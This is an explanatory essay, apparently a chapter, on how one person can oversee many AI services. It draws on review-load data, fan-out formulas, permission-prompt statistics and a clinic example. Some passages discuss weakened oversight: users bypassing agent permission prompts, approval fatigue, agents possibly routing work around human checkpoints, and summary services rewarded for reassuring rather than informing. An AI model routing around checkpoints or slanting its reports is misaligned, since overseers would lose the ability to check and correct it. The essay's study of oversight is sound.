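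Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold in the same model, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. He and colleagues also checked whether an AI-written change was followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author more often than by a new feature. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they had no records of which files each change touched, so a later fix may have been unrelated to the earlier change. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and accept that they may have missed slower damage, which seems right. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, the old human comments may seldom have concerned serious faults, or the faults may not have surfaced yet.

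The study also can't show that the silent approvals were nominal, because a reviewer may read 60 lines carefully and have nothing to add, and the logs don't record reading time. It does show that one company, under pressure to produce more, let careful human review cover a much smaller share of its work, and that its chosen measure of success didn't reflect this decline. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit tool budgets, so other firms may see a smaller or slower change.

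### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to study how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because some apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%.

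Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up would produce a 1.3-fold overall gain if about 64% of the work behind a release had not become faster. This is only an illustration, since commits measure activity and not time.

Demirer and colleagues fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Suppose AI output at one stage grows without limit while human effort at the next stays fixed. Their model then caps the gain at

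(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. With *σ* = 0.5 this becomes 1/(1 − *θ*), the same form as Amdahl's ceiling, and *θ* = 0.8 gives 5. With *σ* = 0.25 the cap is only about 1.7. The model is pessimistic in holding human effort fixed, since people can move time from writing to reviewing, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a significant simplification.

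The figures show that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, and the researchers infer that human bottlenecks are the cause, but they didn't measure review. Review is a plausible bottleneck, but so are deciding what to build, testing it and waiting for a sensible release date. The typical adopter of an AI agent in the sample made two or three commits a week in public projects, and many such developers may never have had a reviewer. The main results also exclude private company code, where formal review is probably more common. He and colleagues provide much more direct evidence for someone setting up a human integrator, though it comes from a single firm.

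### Checking less, adding reviewers or limiting output

A manager who receives 80 outputs a day and can check 40, at nine minutes each, has to check less, add reviewers or limit output. If she doesn't decide, she will end up checking less, either by giving every output 4.5 minutes or by giving half of them nine minutes and the rest none. Naito cites a study of patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman that gives some idea of what shorter checks do. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

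A better way to save time is to drop a specific part of the check, so that the manager knows exactly what she is no longer checking. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that reviewers of scientific papers mostly disregard the prose. Reviewers used to treat good writing as a sign of careful work because it took effort, but now anyone can produce it with AI. The clinic manager could similarly stop judging how well the services' descriptions of their changes are written. If this cut an average check from nine minutes to six, her capacity would rise from 40 to 60 before fitting.

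A second reviewer doubles the time available for checking individual outputs, but the work of fitting the outputs together is harder to divide. Two people have 720 minutes between them, and eighty checks use all of it. That leaves no time for fitting the outputs together, which takes an hour, or for the reviewers to tell each other what they have found. If one checks privacy and the other checks reporting, neither may notice the clash over patients' names.

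AI reviewers cost less than human reviewers, but adding more of them helps less than one might expect because they often repeat each other. The evidence comes mainly from reviews of scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, which is useful, but somebody has to find the wrong ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey after a large trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference, in which 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

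Limiting output is simplest where the person who reviews the work also orders it. The clinic's manager could allow no more than ten outputs in the queue and have the services pause when it is full. At 36 checks a day, the average time in the queue would be no more than 100 minutes, by Little's law. Paid services would stand idle and some improvements would arrive later, so she would have to choose which requests to start. Choosing usually takes less time than reviewing the results of every request.

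A limit on the number of outputs can lead to bigger outputs. Even without such a limit, the median pull request at the company that He et al. studied grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company could presumably have limited output, but it had set a target that rewarded producing more. A manager whose superiors reward her for the number of releases will find it hard to keep a limit, whatever the result of the calculation.

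### Limiting flow without judging content

Patent offices, courts and scientific journals don't commission the work they review, and anyone may send them more. Naito writes their constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items in a period, *L* the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. He argues, as he did in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), that review becomes nominal once *V* × *L* persistently exceeds *C*. The argument assumes that people are held responsible for errors, that capacity grows slowly, and that submitters can easily increase their output.

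An institution may fail to notice that overloaded reviewers are missing more errors, because it sees only the errors they catch. If reviewers check *V* items, a share *p* of which contain an error, and detect a share *d* of those errors, they catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). With 400 items, a 5% error rate and 80% detection, they catch 16 errors and miss four. If the number of items doubles to 800, and halving the time per item also halves detection to 40%, they still catch 16 errors but miss 24.

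More accurate AI would reduce *p*, but Naito points out that this may not be enough. If volume triples while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half. He doesn't mention that good approvals would more than triple. That tradeoff might be worth it for a drug regulator, but it might not be in a field where a single failure is intolerable.

Hiring solves the problem only temporarily if demand keeps compounding. Suppose the total work *V* × *L* grows at a yearly rate *g*, while capacity stays fixed at *s* times the initial work. (Here *s* is a ratio, not the check time in the queue formula.) Work overtakes capacity after ln *s*/ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by about 2.6 years. Lowering the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles whatever time remains. These results hold only while the growth continues.

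Naito therefore wants to limit what enters review. His proposal, Flow-by-Flow, scores each submission by things a machine can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. He excludes quality because an AI judge would add its own errors and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect. The method divides each count by the median for past submissions, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results, with weights that each institution has to estimate. If every weight is 1, a patent application with twice the median number of pages and three times the median number of claims scores 6.

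Each verified person gets an allowance of ordinary submissions, which join the queue directly. The institution also caps reviewers' time, for instance at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Because the cap applies to hours actually worked, a bad score can't overload the reviewers. But the cap can't stop the queue from growing, so the institution also has to control what enters it.

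Submissions that have high scores or exceed the allowance must take a slower route. Naito sets four requirements to keep this route from becoming another way to flood the reviewers. It must involve no judgment of content, and the reviewers' time it uses must not grow in proportion to the number of submissions. It must require an identified person's time instead of money, and must require that time separately for each submission. His example is a supervised wait at an office, lasting two hours for a basic case and 16 hours for one whose score is eight times the threshold. He doesn't recommend this as it stands and offers it only to show that the requirements are compatible.

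Waiting would be hardest for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people who can't spare the time. Rich applicants could pay others to wait. By Naito's figures, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter an applicant whose submission is worth 10,000 to them, whose waiting costs 30 an hour and whose score is twice the threshold. Some laws guarantee a decision within a reasonable time. Identity checks create personal data. Applicants can also use AI to rewrite a submission so that it scores lower without being easier to review.

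Naito simulated the scheme with 100,000 random combinations of assumed growth rates and effects. In 91.2% of them, it postponed overload longer than extra reviewers alone did, with a median gain of three years. These results depend on his assumptions, since no institution has tried the scheme. The advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to defeat the score within about six years, and he thinks they might do so in only one or two. Limits on the number of submissions per person hold up better, at least where volume is growing quickly and administering them takes no resources away from review. Even with the full scheme, half of the demand in the median run exceeds capacity by the tenth year, so the institution has to turn it away or make it wait.

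## Working out how many services one person can manage

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one manager directs. The clinic's manager has eight AI services, more than most traditional advice recommends for human subordinates. That advice may not apply to machines, and its basis is weak even for people. A better method, from research on robots, estimates how many machines one person can manage from two measurable times.

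### Counting relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, published the best-known argument for a small span in 1933. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it. Graicunas begins with General Sir Ian Hamilton's military rule of thumb that one brain can effectively handle three to six others, and tries to explain it by counting relationships.

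Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick while Harry is present and with Harry while Dick is present, and people behave differently in company, so that makes two more. Finally, he has to remember what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. With *n* subordinates there are *n* individual relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) between colleagues and *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) involving groups, for a total of

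*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

The total is 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 1,080 for eight. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four, except in routine work.

The count doesn't really support the limit. Graicunas derived the limit from the count by assuming that a supervisor can watch no more than 12 relationships between colleagues and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. The totals also depend on how he counted. If each pair and each group counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships and eight produce 283.

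Most of the 1,080 relationships don't arise with AI services. Group relationships account for 1,016 of them, and a translation service that never interacts with the pricing service works the same whether or not the pricing service is there. The manager still has to deal with eight services, the six or so pairs that share data closely, and an occasional trio, such as the three additions to the text message. Graicunas himself allowed larger spans where subordinates' work doesn't overlap, and this attention to overlap is the part of his argument worth keeping. His example is a British infantry general in the First World War who directed six people, three of whom commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

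Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected that principles of this kind are like proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. The advice to keep spans small conflicts with the equally plausible advice to keep the number of levels small. He illustrated this with two recommendations for a small health department. One is to appoint a head nurse and a chief inspector, because the health officer is overloaded with all eleven employees reporting to him. The other is to abolish those two posts, because they cause delay and keep trained staff from nursing and inspecting.

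Both recommendations sound sensible, because a narrow span means questions must go up to a common superior and answers come back down, while a wide span gives the superior less control over each person. Simon noted that advocates of a small span had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. The clinic's manager could cut her span from eight to five by putting a coordinating service in charge of four others, but she would then see less of what those four do. To judge whether that is worthwhile, she needs to know how much of her attention each service takes.

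### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers have tried to measure how many robots one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot or service can work usefully without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working usefully again. Fan-out is the number of robots or services one person can keep usefully at work.

Suppose a service works alone for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of the manager's time. It takes up six minutes in every 36, or one sixth of her attention, so six such services would take up all of it. In general,

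fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich proposed this relationship in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They wrote "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because, they reasoned, most of the work happens in the user's head and can't be timed directly.

Some versions of the formula leave out the "+ 1". *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time includes time when the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, as a car does while someone steers. If the robot works throughout the interaction, activity time is neglect time plus interaction time, which gives the formula above. If it stops during the interaction, the "+ 1" disappears, and 30 minutes of neglect with six of interaction gives five. An AI service usually stands idle while the manager decides what to do with its result,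 so she could have six services in rotation, but only five would be working at any moment.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If waiting and regaining context add four minutes to the six, fan-out falls from six to four. The manager spends time regaining context, but the waiting time is time a service spends in a queue while she is busy elsewhere. Putting both in the denominator is a rough correction, and Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

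Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining context is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They expected regaining context to be harder with robots of different kinds, because the user has to remember what each one can do as well as what it was doing. The clinic's eight services all do different jobs, so a figure measured with identical machines is probably too high for her.

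The basic formula also assumes that the manager is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If that threshold applied to the manager, a calculated fan-out of six would mean about four services in practice. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which several operators shared a set of robots, also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

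### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. In one competition, eight people each ran eight races with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a better type bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and the best type planned a route around the obstacles it could sense nearby. All three types had the same controls. Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out as the average number of robots making progress.

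| Type of robot | Original maze | Fewer obstacles | Original obstacle density, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

With the best robots, fan-out ranged from about four to nine depending on the maze and the display. A claim like "one person can manage five robots" therefore means very little without a description of the task and the display.

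In the original maze, activity time divided by fan-out came to about three for every type of robot. Olsen and Wood had predicted a constant value because the controls were the same. This supports the equation only indirectly, because they calculated interaction effort from the equation instead of measuring it separately. Conditions in the races were also unusually good. The robots never crashed, and cash prizes encouraged a level of effort that a manager would have to keep up all year. Olsen and Wood offered the prizes because some people in earlier sessions had collected their pay without trying very hard.

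They also found that measuring neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck gave figures much longer than in actual use, because users saw trouble coming and stepped in, or didn't trust the robot with distant goals. For the same reason, the clinic's manager should record how long she actually leaves a service alone, not how long its developer says it can run.

Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising simulated military drones. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones that were attacking air defenses. After up to two hours of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer support:

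- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a visual timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Adding the measured waiting times to the basic formula lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% when arming and firing were automatic, and by as much as 67% at other levels of support. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a drone in the operator's queue.

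People whose support included suggested changes spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the busier session, they weren't effectively controlling the four they had. Advice from a computer can evidently distract people from the work it is meant to help with.

Each level had only three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from them. They also kept the number of drones at four, so their limits are untested predictions. The large share of unnoticed problems is more useful for the clinic. An AI service that finishes or gets stuck can send a message, which should shorten some of these waits. But a service that has misunderstood its task may keep working and send nothing, so the manager has no reason to check on it.

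### Why longer runs help less than they seem to

According to the basic formula, doubling neglect time nearly doubles fan-out if interaction time stays the same. Developers have been making agents that can work alone for longer, but this doesn't by itself mean that one person can manage dozens of them, because interaction time may also rise. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the two times aren't independent. They give the example of a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic, so writing the instructions takes more time than the robot saves.

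With AI services, reading the results can have the same effect. After 30 minutes the privacy service may have changed one rule. After a full day it may have changed 15, and the manager hasn't seen any of the decisions behind them. Suppose each interaction takes a fixed time *a* plus a fraction *b* of the time the service worked unseen. If *N* is neglect time,

fan-out = *N*/(*a* + *bN*) + 1.

As *N* grows, *a* matters less, and fan-out approaches but never reaches 1 + 1/*b*. If *b* is 0.1, so that ten minutes of unseen work add one minute of checking, the limit is 11. The following figures are illustrative, not measured, and assume *a* = 3 minutes and *b* = 0.1.

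| Neglect time | Fan-out if interaction always takes 6 minutes | Interaction time if it grows | Fan-out if interaction time grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 6 minutes | 6 |
| 1 hour | 11 | 9 minutes | 7.7 |
| 2 hours | 21 | 15 minutes | 9 |
| 4 hours | 41 | 27 minutes | 9.9 |
| 8 hours | 81 | 51 minutes | 10.4 |

Lengthening each run from half an hour to eight hours multiplies the unattended work of each service by 16 but less than doubles the number of services one person can manage. Long runs have other advantages, such as fewer interruptions, but a service that misreads its instructions in the first minute can waste the whole day.

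Nobody seems to have measured *b* for AI services. Olsen and Wood saw interaction effort rise with activity time when they tested the bouncing robots at five speeds. Slower robots take longer to reach an obstacle, so activity time rose from about 4.0 to 13.5. Interaction effort rose from 2.5 to 3.5, and a straight line through the five results has a slope of about 0.1, which matches the illustration only by coincidence. Olsen and Wood suggest that effort rose because users had more robots to monitor and switch between, not because they had more unseen work to read. The simplest robots didn't show the same rise.

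The same test shows a weakness in using fan-out as a target. Slowing the bouncing robots from the highest speed to the lowest raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, although each robot covered less ground per minute. A slower AI service would likewise raise the manager's fan-out without doing any more for the clinic.

To raise the ceiling, she has to lower *b*, which falls when checking time depends less on how long the service worked. A security service might search for eight hours and report one way to break in, which the manager can confirm in five minutes by following the steps. Automatic tests of the whole release have a similar effect if they cover faults she would otherwise have to look for. A short, accurate record of the service's choices and its reasons could also help. But *b* also falls if she reads a smaller part of each result, and then her approval becomes closer to nominal.

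### People running several AI agents

There is still little direct evidence on how many agents people manage. The most relevant figures come from Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which recorded how many coding agents were active at once. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring software teams. Even people who had ever run several agents at once spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent. The heaviest users, who had reached at least four at once, spent 13.8% of their time with two agents active and 3.9% with four or more.

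For the heaviest users, that is an average of about 1.3 active agents, if "four or more" usually means four. Jellyfish Research attributes this to people giving one agent an instruction, waiting, and then turning to another, so that the agents mostly work one at a time. This resembles Olsen and Wood's results for their simplest robots more than their results for the robots that planned a route. But the figures reflect what people chose to do, and some people may have had only one task worth giving to an agent.

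Typical run lengths also suggest that one person can manage only a few services. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic of how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If a person needs 45 seconds to read the result of a 45-second run and reply, fan-out is two. A 45-minute run with five minutes of interaction gives a fan-out of ten, but only one run in a thousand is that long. Run length can also exceed neglect time, because an agent can go wrong well before it stops.

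Neglect time probably depends on the manager as well as the service. Anthropic found in its data on agent sessions that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. It also found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. A manager who understands data retention may therefore be able to leave the privacy service alone for longer than one who doesn't, though the finding doesn't show that she would check its work any faster.

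Anthropic's engineers report a shift toward higher-level work managing AI systems. These are self-reports from people at a company that builds the tools, and they don't show how many agents each engineer can manage.

The time people spend managing agents is also hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the time people spend with Claude Code from the messages they type. METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that an agent can start further sessions and write messages that look like a person's. A check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the problem was probably small in that sample, but it could grow as more people have agents direct other agents.

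Practitioners report larger numbers than the Jellyfish data suggests. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou says he runs his company with five to twenty agents on a busy day and can manage about half a dozen. His agents typically finish in a couple of minutes and then need a decision from him. With two-minute runs, a fan-out of six leaves 24 seconds for each interaction, which is enough to choose between two headlines but not to check a contract. He admits that on overloaded days he approves emails he hasn't really read. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, warns that a person with 20 agents can feel fully busy without getting 20 agents' worth of finished work. These accounts may be consistent with the Jellyfish data, since most of twenty open agents may be waiting for their user at any given moment.

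### Finding the number at the clinic

The manager can apply the formula to her own figures. Each service delivers five outputs in a 360-minute day, or one every 72 minutes, and a check takes nine minutes. Neglect time is therefore 63 minutes, and fan-out is 63/9 + 1 = 8. She has eight services, which by this formula seems to be exactly the number she can manage.

But the formula treats the services as independent, like robots in separate parts of a maze, and leaves no time for combining their results. With an hour for combining and a load of 80%, she can check about 25 outputs a day, the work of five services. At a load of 70%, she has time for four. These figures may be a little low, since fewer services would need somewhat less combining, but they are still well below eight.

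Counting services is convenient but crude, because the services differ so much. Each change to data retention takes her half an hour, and each translated reminder takes two minutes. If both services need her equally often, the privacy service takes as much of her day as 15 translation services. She would do better to add up the minutes for each service than to multiply an average by eight, and to include the time she needs to remember what the service was doing. She can record that time for a week or two, along with how long it is before each service needs her again.

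Olsen and Goodrich also describe a direct test, which is to add robots until performance stops improving. The manager could add services one at a time in the same way, but the number of approved outputs would be a poor measure of performance. A simulated robot that gets no attention stops at an obstacle, so the user's overload shows up in the results. An AI service whose output gets a two-second approval goes straight on to its next task, so the number of approvals will keep rising long after she has stopped checking properly. She should count only outputs that received a full check, and compare the faults that appear over the following months in work approved before and after each service was added.

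## Choosing what the person sees: exceptions, samples, summaries and layers

At a load of 80%, the clinic's manager has time for an hour of fitting and about 25 proper checks a day, but 40 outputs arrive. She could check only the outputs that a rule flags as exceptional, or a random sample. She could also read summaries instead of the full outputs, or let services below her settle the routine problems and send her the hard ones. Each option saves time by showing her less, and she is especially likely to miss a fault that is visible only when two outputs are read together.

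### Exceptions, and who sets the threshold

In management by exception, routine results go through without the manager, and she sees only those that cross some threshold. The threshold usually depends on the stakes and how easily a mistake can be reversed. A clumsy sentence in a help text does little harm and takes a minute to fix, whereas nobody can restore patients' names once the system has erased them. The stakes include the harm a mistake does before anyone is likely to notice it, even if it can be corrected later. For example, giving the nurse a corrected list of missed appointments in July doesn't help a patient who needed a phone call in June.

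Drexler suggests that AI could do the sorting using predictive models of human approval, trained on news, history, fiction, law and other records of people doing things and other people reacting. He expects such models to be imperfect, but better at predicting whether people will be concerned about something than whether they will approve of it. A system could consult a person when the models predict concern and approval is uncertain. He says this could help to "focus scarce human attention" in biomedical research.

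He gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the threshold depends on. Let *q* be the predicted probability that the manager would approve an output. Going ahead without her has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*H*, where *H* is the harm from an output she would have rejected. Dropping the output has an expected loss of *qB*, where *B* is the benefit of one she would have approved. Asking her costs *c*, the value of her time. If her answers are always right, asking is the best choice when *c* is smaller than both losses, so when

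*c*/*B* < *q* < 1 − *c*/*H*.

Suppose *c* is 10 and *B* is 100. If a mistake in a help text would cost 50 to fix, the system should ask when *q* is between 10% and 80%. If a mistake in a rule that erases records might cost 10,000, the system should ask when *q* is between 10% and 99.9%.

Setting *H*, *B* and *c* means judging what matters to the clinic, so it takes the same authority as deciding on a release. The value of *c* also changes from day to day, because asking the manager takes her time, which is worth more when she is busy. If *c* doubles, the upper limit for help texts falls from 80% to 60%, and more of them go through unseen. That may be sensible, but she should know about it.

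In practice, the threshold may be in a file that the manager has never opened. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. At a checkpoint, work pauses until a person gives permission or information. A written specification sets the checkpoints and the limits on the agents, and the running system enforces both without relying on the agents to restrain themselves. This makes the rule explicit and hard to skip, but whoever writes the specification decides what reaches a person. Since the agents can rearrange parts of the graph while it runs, the writer must also specify whether they may route work around a checkpoint.

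Letting people set the threshold for their own interruptions also causes a problem, because they turn the interruptions off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of the coding agent had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

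In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default, on its individual and team plans, with a classifier meant to block agent actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. The classifier also checks where an action sends data, because code that routinely goes to the team's private store would be leaked if sent to a public one. Organizations can add actions that the classifier must never allow.

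The company tested this on 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

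These figures come from a vendor and support its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. The gap is so large that the direction of the difference is probably right, at least for single commands that are obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Faults that arise from combining services are harder to sort. Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. An approval model can reject a plan whose bad effects someone has already forecast, but it can miss effects that nobody foresaw. At the clinic, the rule that erases names would reach the manager because it is irreversible, and she would approve it as a sensible privacy measure. The list of missed appointments is easy to correct, so it would go through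 without her, and the two would still conflict. A threshold applied to each output separately would not catch this. The clinic needs a rule about connections between services, for instance that any change to data used by another service goes to the manager with a list of the services that use it.

### Watching instead of approving each step

A person can also pick out the exceptions herself, by letting a service run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users shift toward this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users interrupted it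 in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action seldom need to interrupt the agent, but those who let it run have to watch it and intervene. On this reading, experienced users have replaced a tedious form of control with a better one, and rules that require a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

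The same figures could also come from people who got tired of the prompts and moved on to harder tasks. Another company post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain the extra interruptions, and that new users start with manual approval, so some of the shift comes from people changing a setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than others from the start.

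Not every interruption catches a mistake. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions in a sample of 500,000, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves.

The later experiment with dangerous commands partly supports Anthropic's case. If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven when prompted, they lose little by giving up the prompts. But the experiment gives no reason to think that they watch closely afterwards. The rise in interruptions does suggest that many users still pay some attention. Neither set of figures includes the share of harmful actions that users interrupted in time, which is needed to judge whether watching works.

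Another concern is that people seem less involved where the work is harder. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The clinic's manager, for example, can't watch eight services work overnight. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise without step-by-step approval, since people can test it before release, and that the shift away from such approval may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

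### What a sample misses

Random sampling suits large numbers of similar, low-stakes outputs. If the translation service produces hundreds of reminders a month, the manager can tolerate an occasional bad one and mostly needs to know whether 1% or 10% of them are wrong. She can estimate that by reading a small sample.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If a share *f* of outputs is faulty and she checks *m* of them at random, the probability that her sample contains no faulty output is

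(1 − *f*)^*m*.

With a 1% fault rate and 50 checks, this is 0.99^50, or about 60%. More often than not, she would see nothing wrong. That assumes she recognizes every fault in front of her. If she recognizes four out of five, the probability of finding nothing rises to 67%. (Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real outputs, can measure how many she recognizes.)

She would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such fault. If she samples a tenth of her 40 daily outputs, that takes about 75 working days, during which the fault keeps reaching patients. Even if she finds no faults in fifty checks, the true fault rate could still be as high as nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

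Sampling works much less well for integration, because the manager has to see all the outputs that conflict. If two outputs conflict and each independently has a 10% chance of being sampled, she sees both only 1% of the time. If three outputs cause a problem only in combination, like the additions to the clinic's text message, she sees all three one time in a thousand. To have an even chance of seeing both outputs in a pair, she would have to sample about 71% of all outputs, which saves very little work. Even then, she might check the two a week apart and not connect them.

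She can catch more conflicts with the same number of checks by sampling groups of related outputs. A two-week release contains 400 outputs at the clinic's usual rate. Suppose they fall into ten groups of 40, each made up of changes that touch the same records. If she checks 40 outputs at random, she has about a 1% chance of seeing both halves of a given conflict. If she picks one group at random and checks all of it, the chance is 10%, provided both halves belong to the same group. Her estimate of the ordinary error rate becomes less precise, since outputs in one group may share the same mistakes. And if the grouping wrongly separates privacy from reporting, checking a single group will never show her both halves. Whoever forms the groups therefore needs the same knowledge of dependencies as whoever divided the work.

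Sampling can also test the threshold for exceptions. If the manager checks a few of each day's unreviewed outputs, she can see whether the threshold is letting ordinary mistakes through, which she would otherwise learn only from complaints.

### Judging an account of the work

A manager who reads a summary is judging a description of the work rather than the work itself. Suppose the privacy service has made 15 changes overnight and the summary reads "Data retention tightened in line with policy, all tests passed." That could be true and still leave out the one fact she needed, which is that names disappear after 90 days. Whoever writes the summary decides which facts she weighs, so the writer has a large influence on a decision they have no authority to make.

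Summaries work best when the decision depends on a few facts that the reader can verify quickly, or when the work hasn't started yet. In Anthropic's August figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People evidently engage more with a plan, which summarizes intended work and is easy to change, than with a stream of separate commands. The figure doesn't show that they rejected the right plans, and many rejections may have been matters of taste, but people who reject plans that often are clearly reading at least part of them.

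Drexler's warning about advisers that gain from having their advice accepted also applies to summaries. If a clinic rated its summary service by how quickly the manager approved the work, it would reward summaries that reassure her. It could instead have her record a decision after reading the summary for a sample of cases, then examine the full work and decide again. Rating the service by how often the two decisions agree would reward it for including anything that would change her decision.

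Competition may work against such a rating. Drexler expects competition to often favor systems that strongly manipulate people's choices unless there is effective counter-pressure. A vendor of summaries has a mild version of this problem, because the manager decides whether to renew the contract and will probably prefer short, calm summaries to long, worrying ones.

### Experiments with AI critics

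A critic, an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work, might correct a misleading summary or point the manager to the part she should read. There is reasonable evidence that critics help people find more faults. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw AI-written critiques next to a summary identified about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics also report problems that don't exist, so someone has to check which ones are real.

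Finding more faults doesn't always lead to better verdicts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers on subjects where they were unlikely to know anything the language model didn't. The studies tested having people consult a model, and then other simple forms of help. Neither found an overall advantage for the assisted groups. An advantage was hard to achieve because they had to beat a model that was already very accurate, or a person using one without any special procedure. The manager is in a somewhat better position than these participants because she knows things about the clinic that nobody has written down, but she may not have that advantage on technical questions about encryption or database design.

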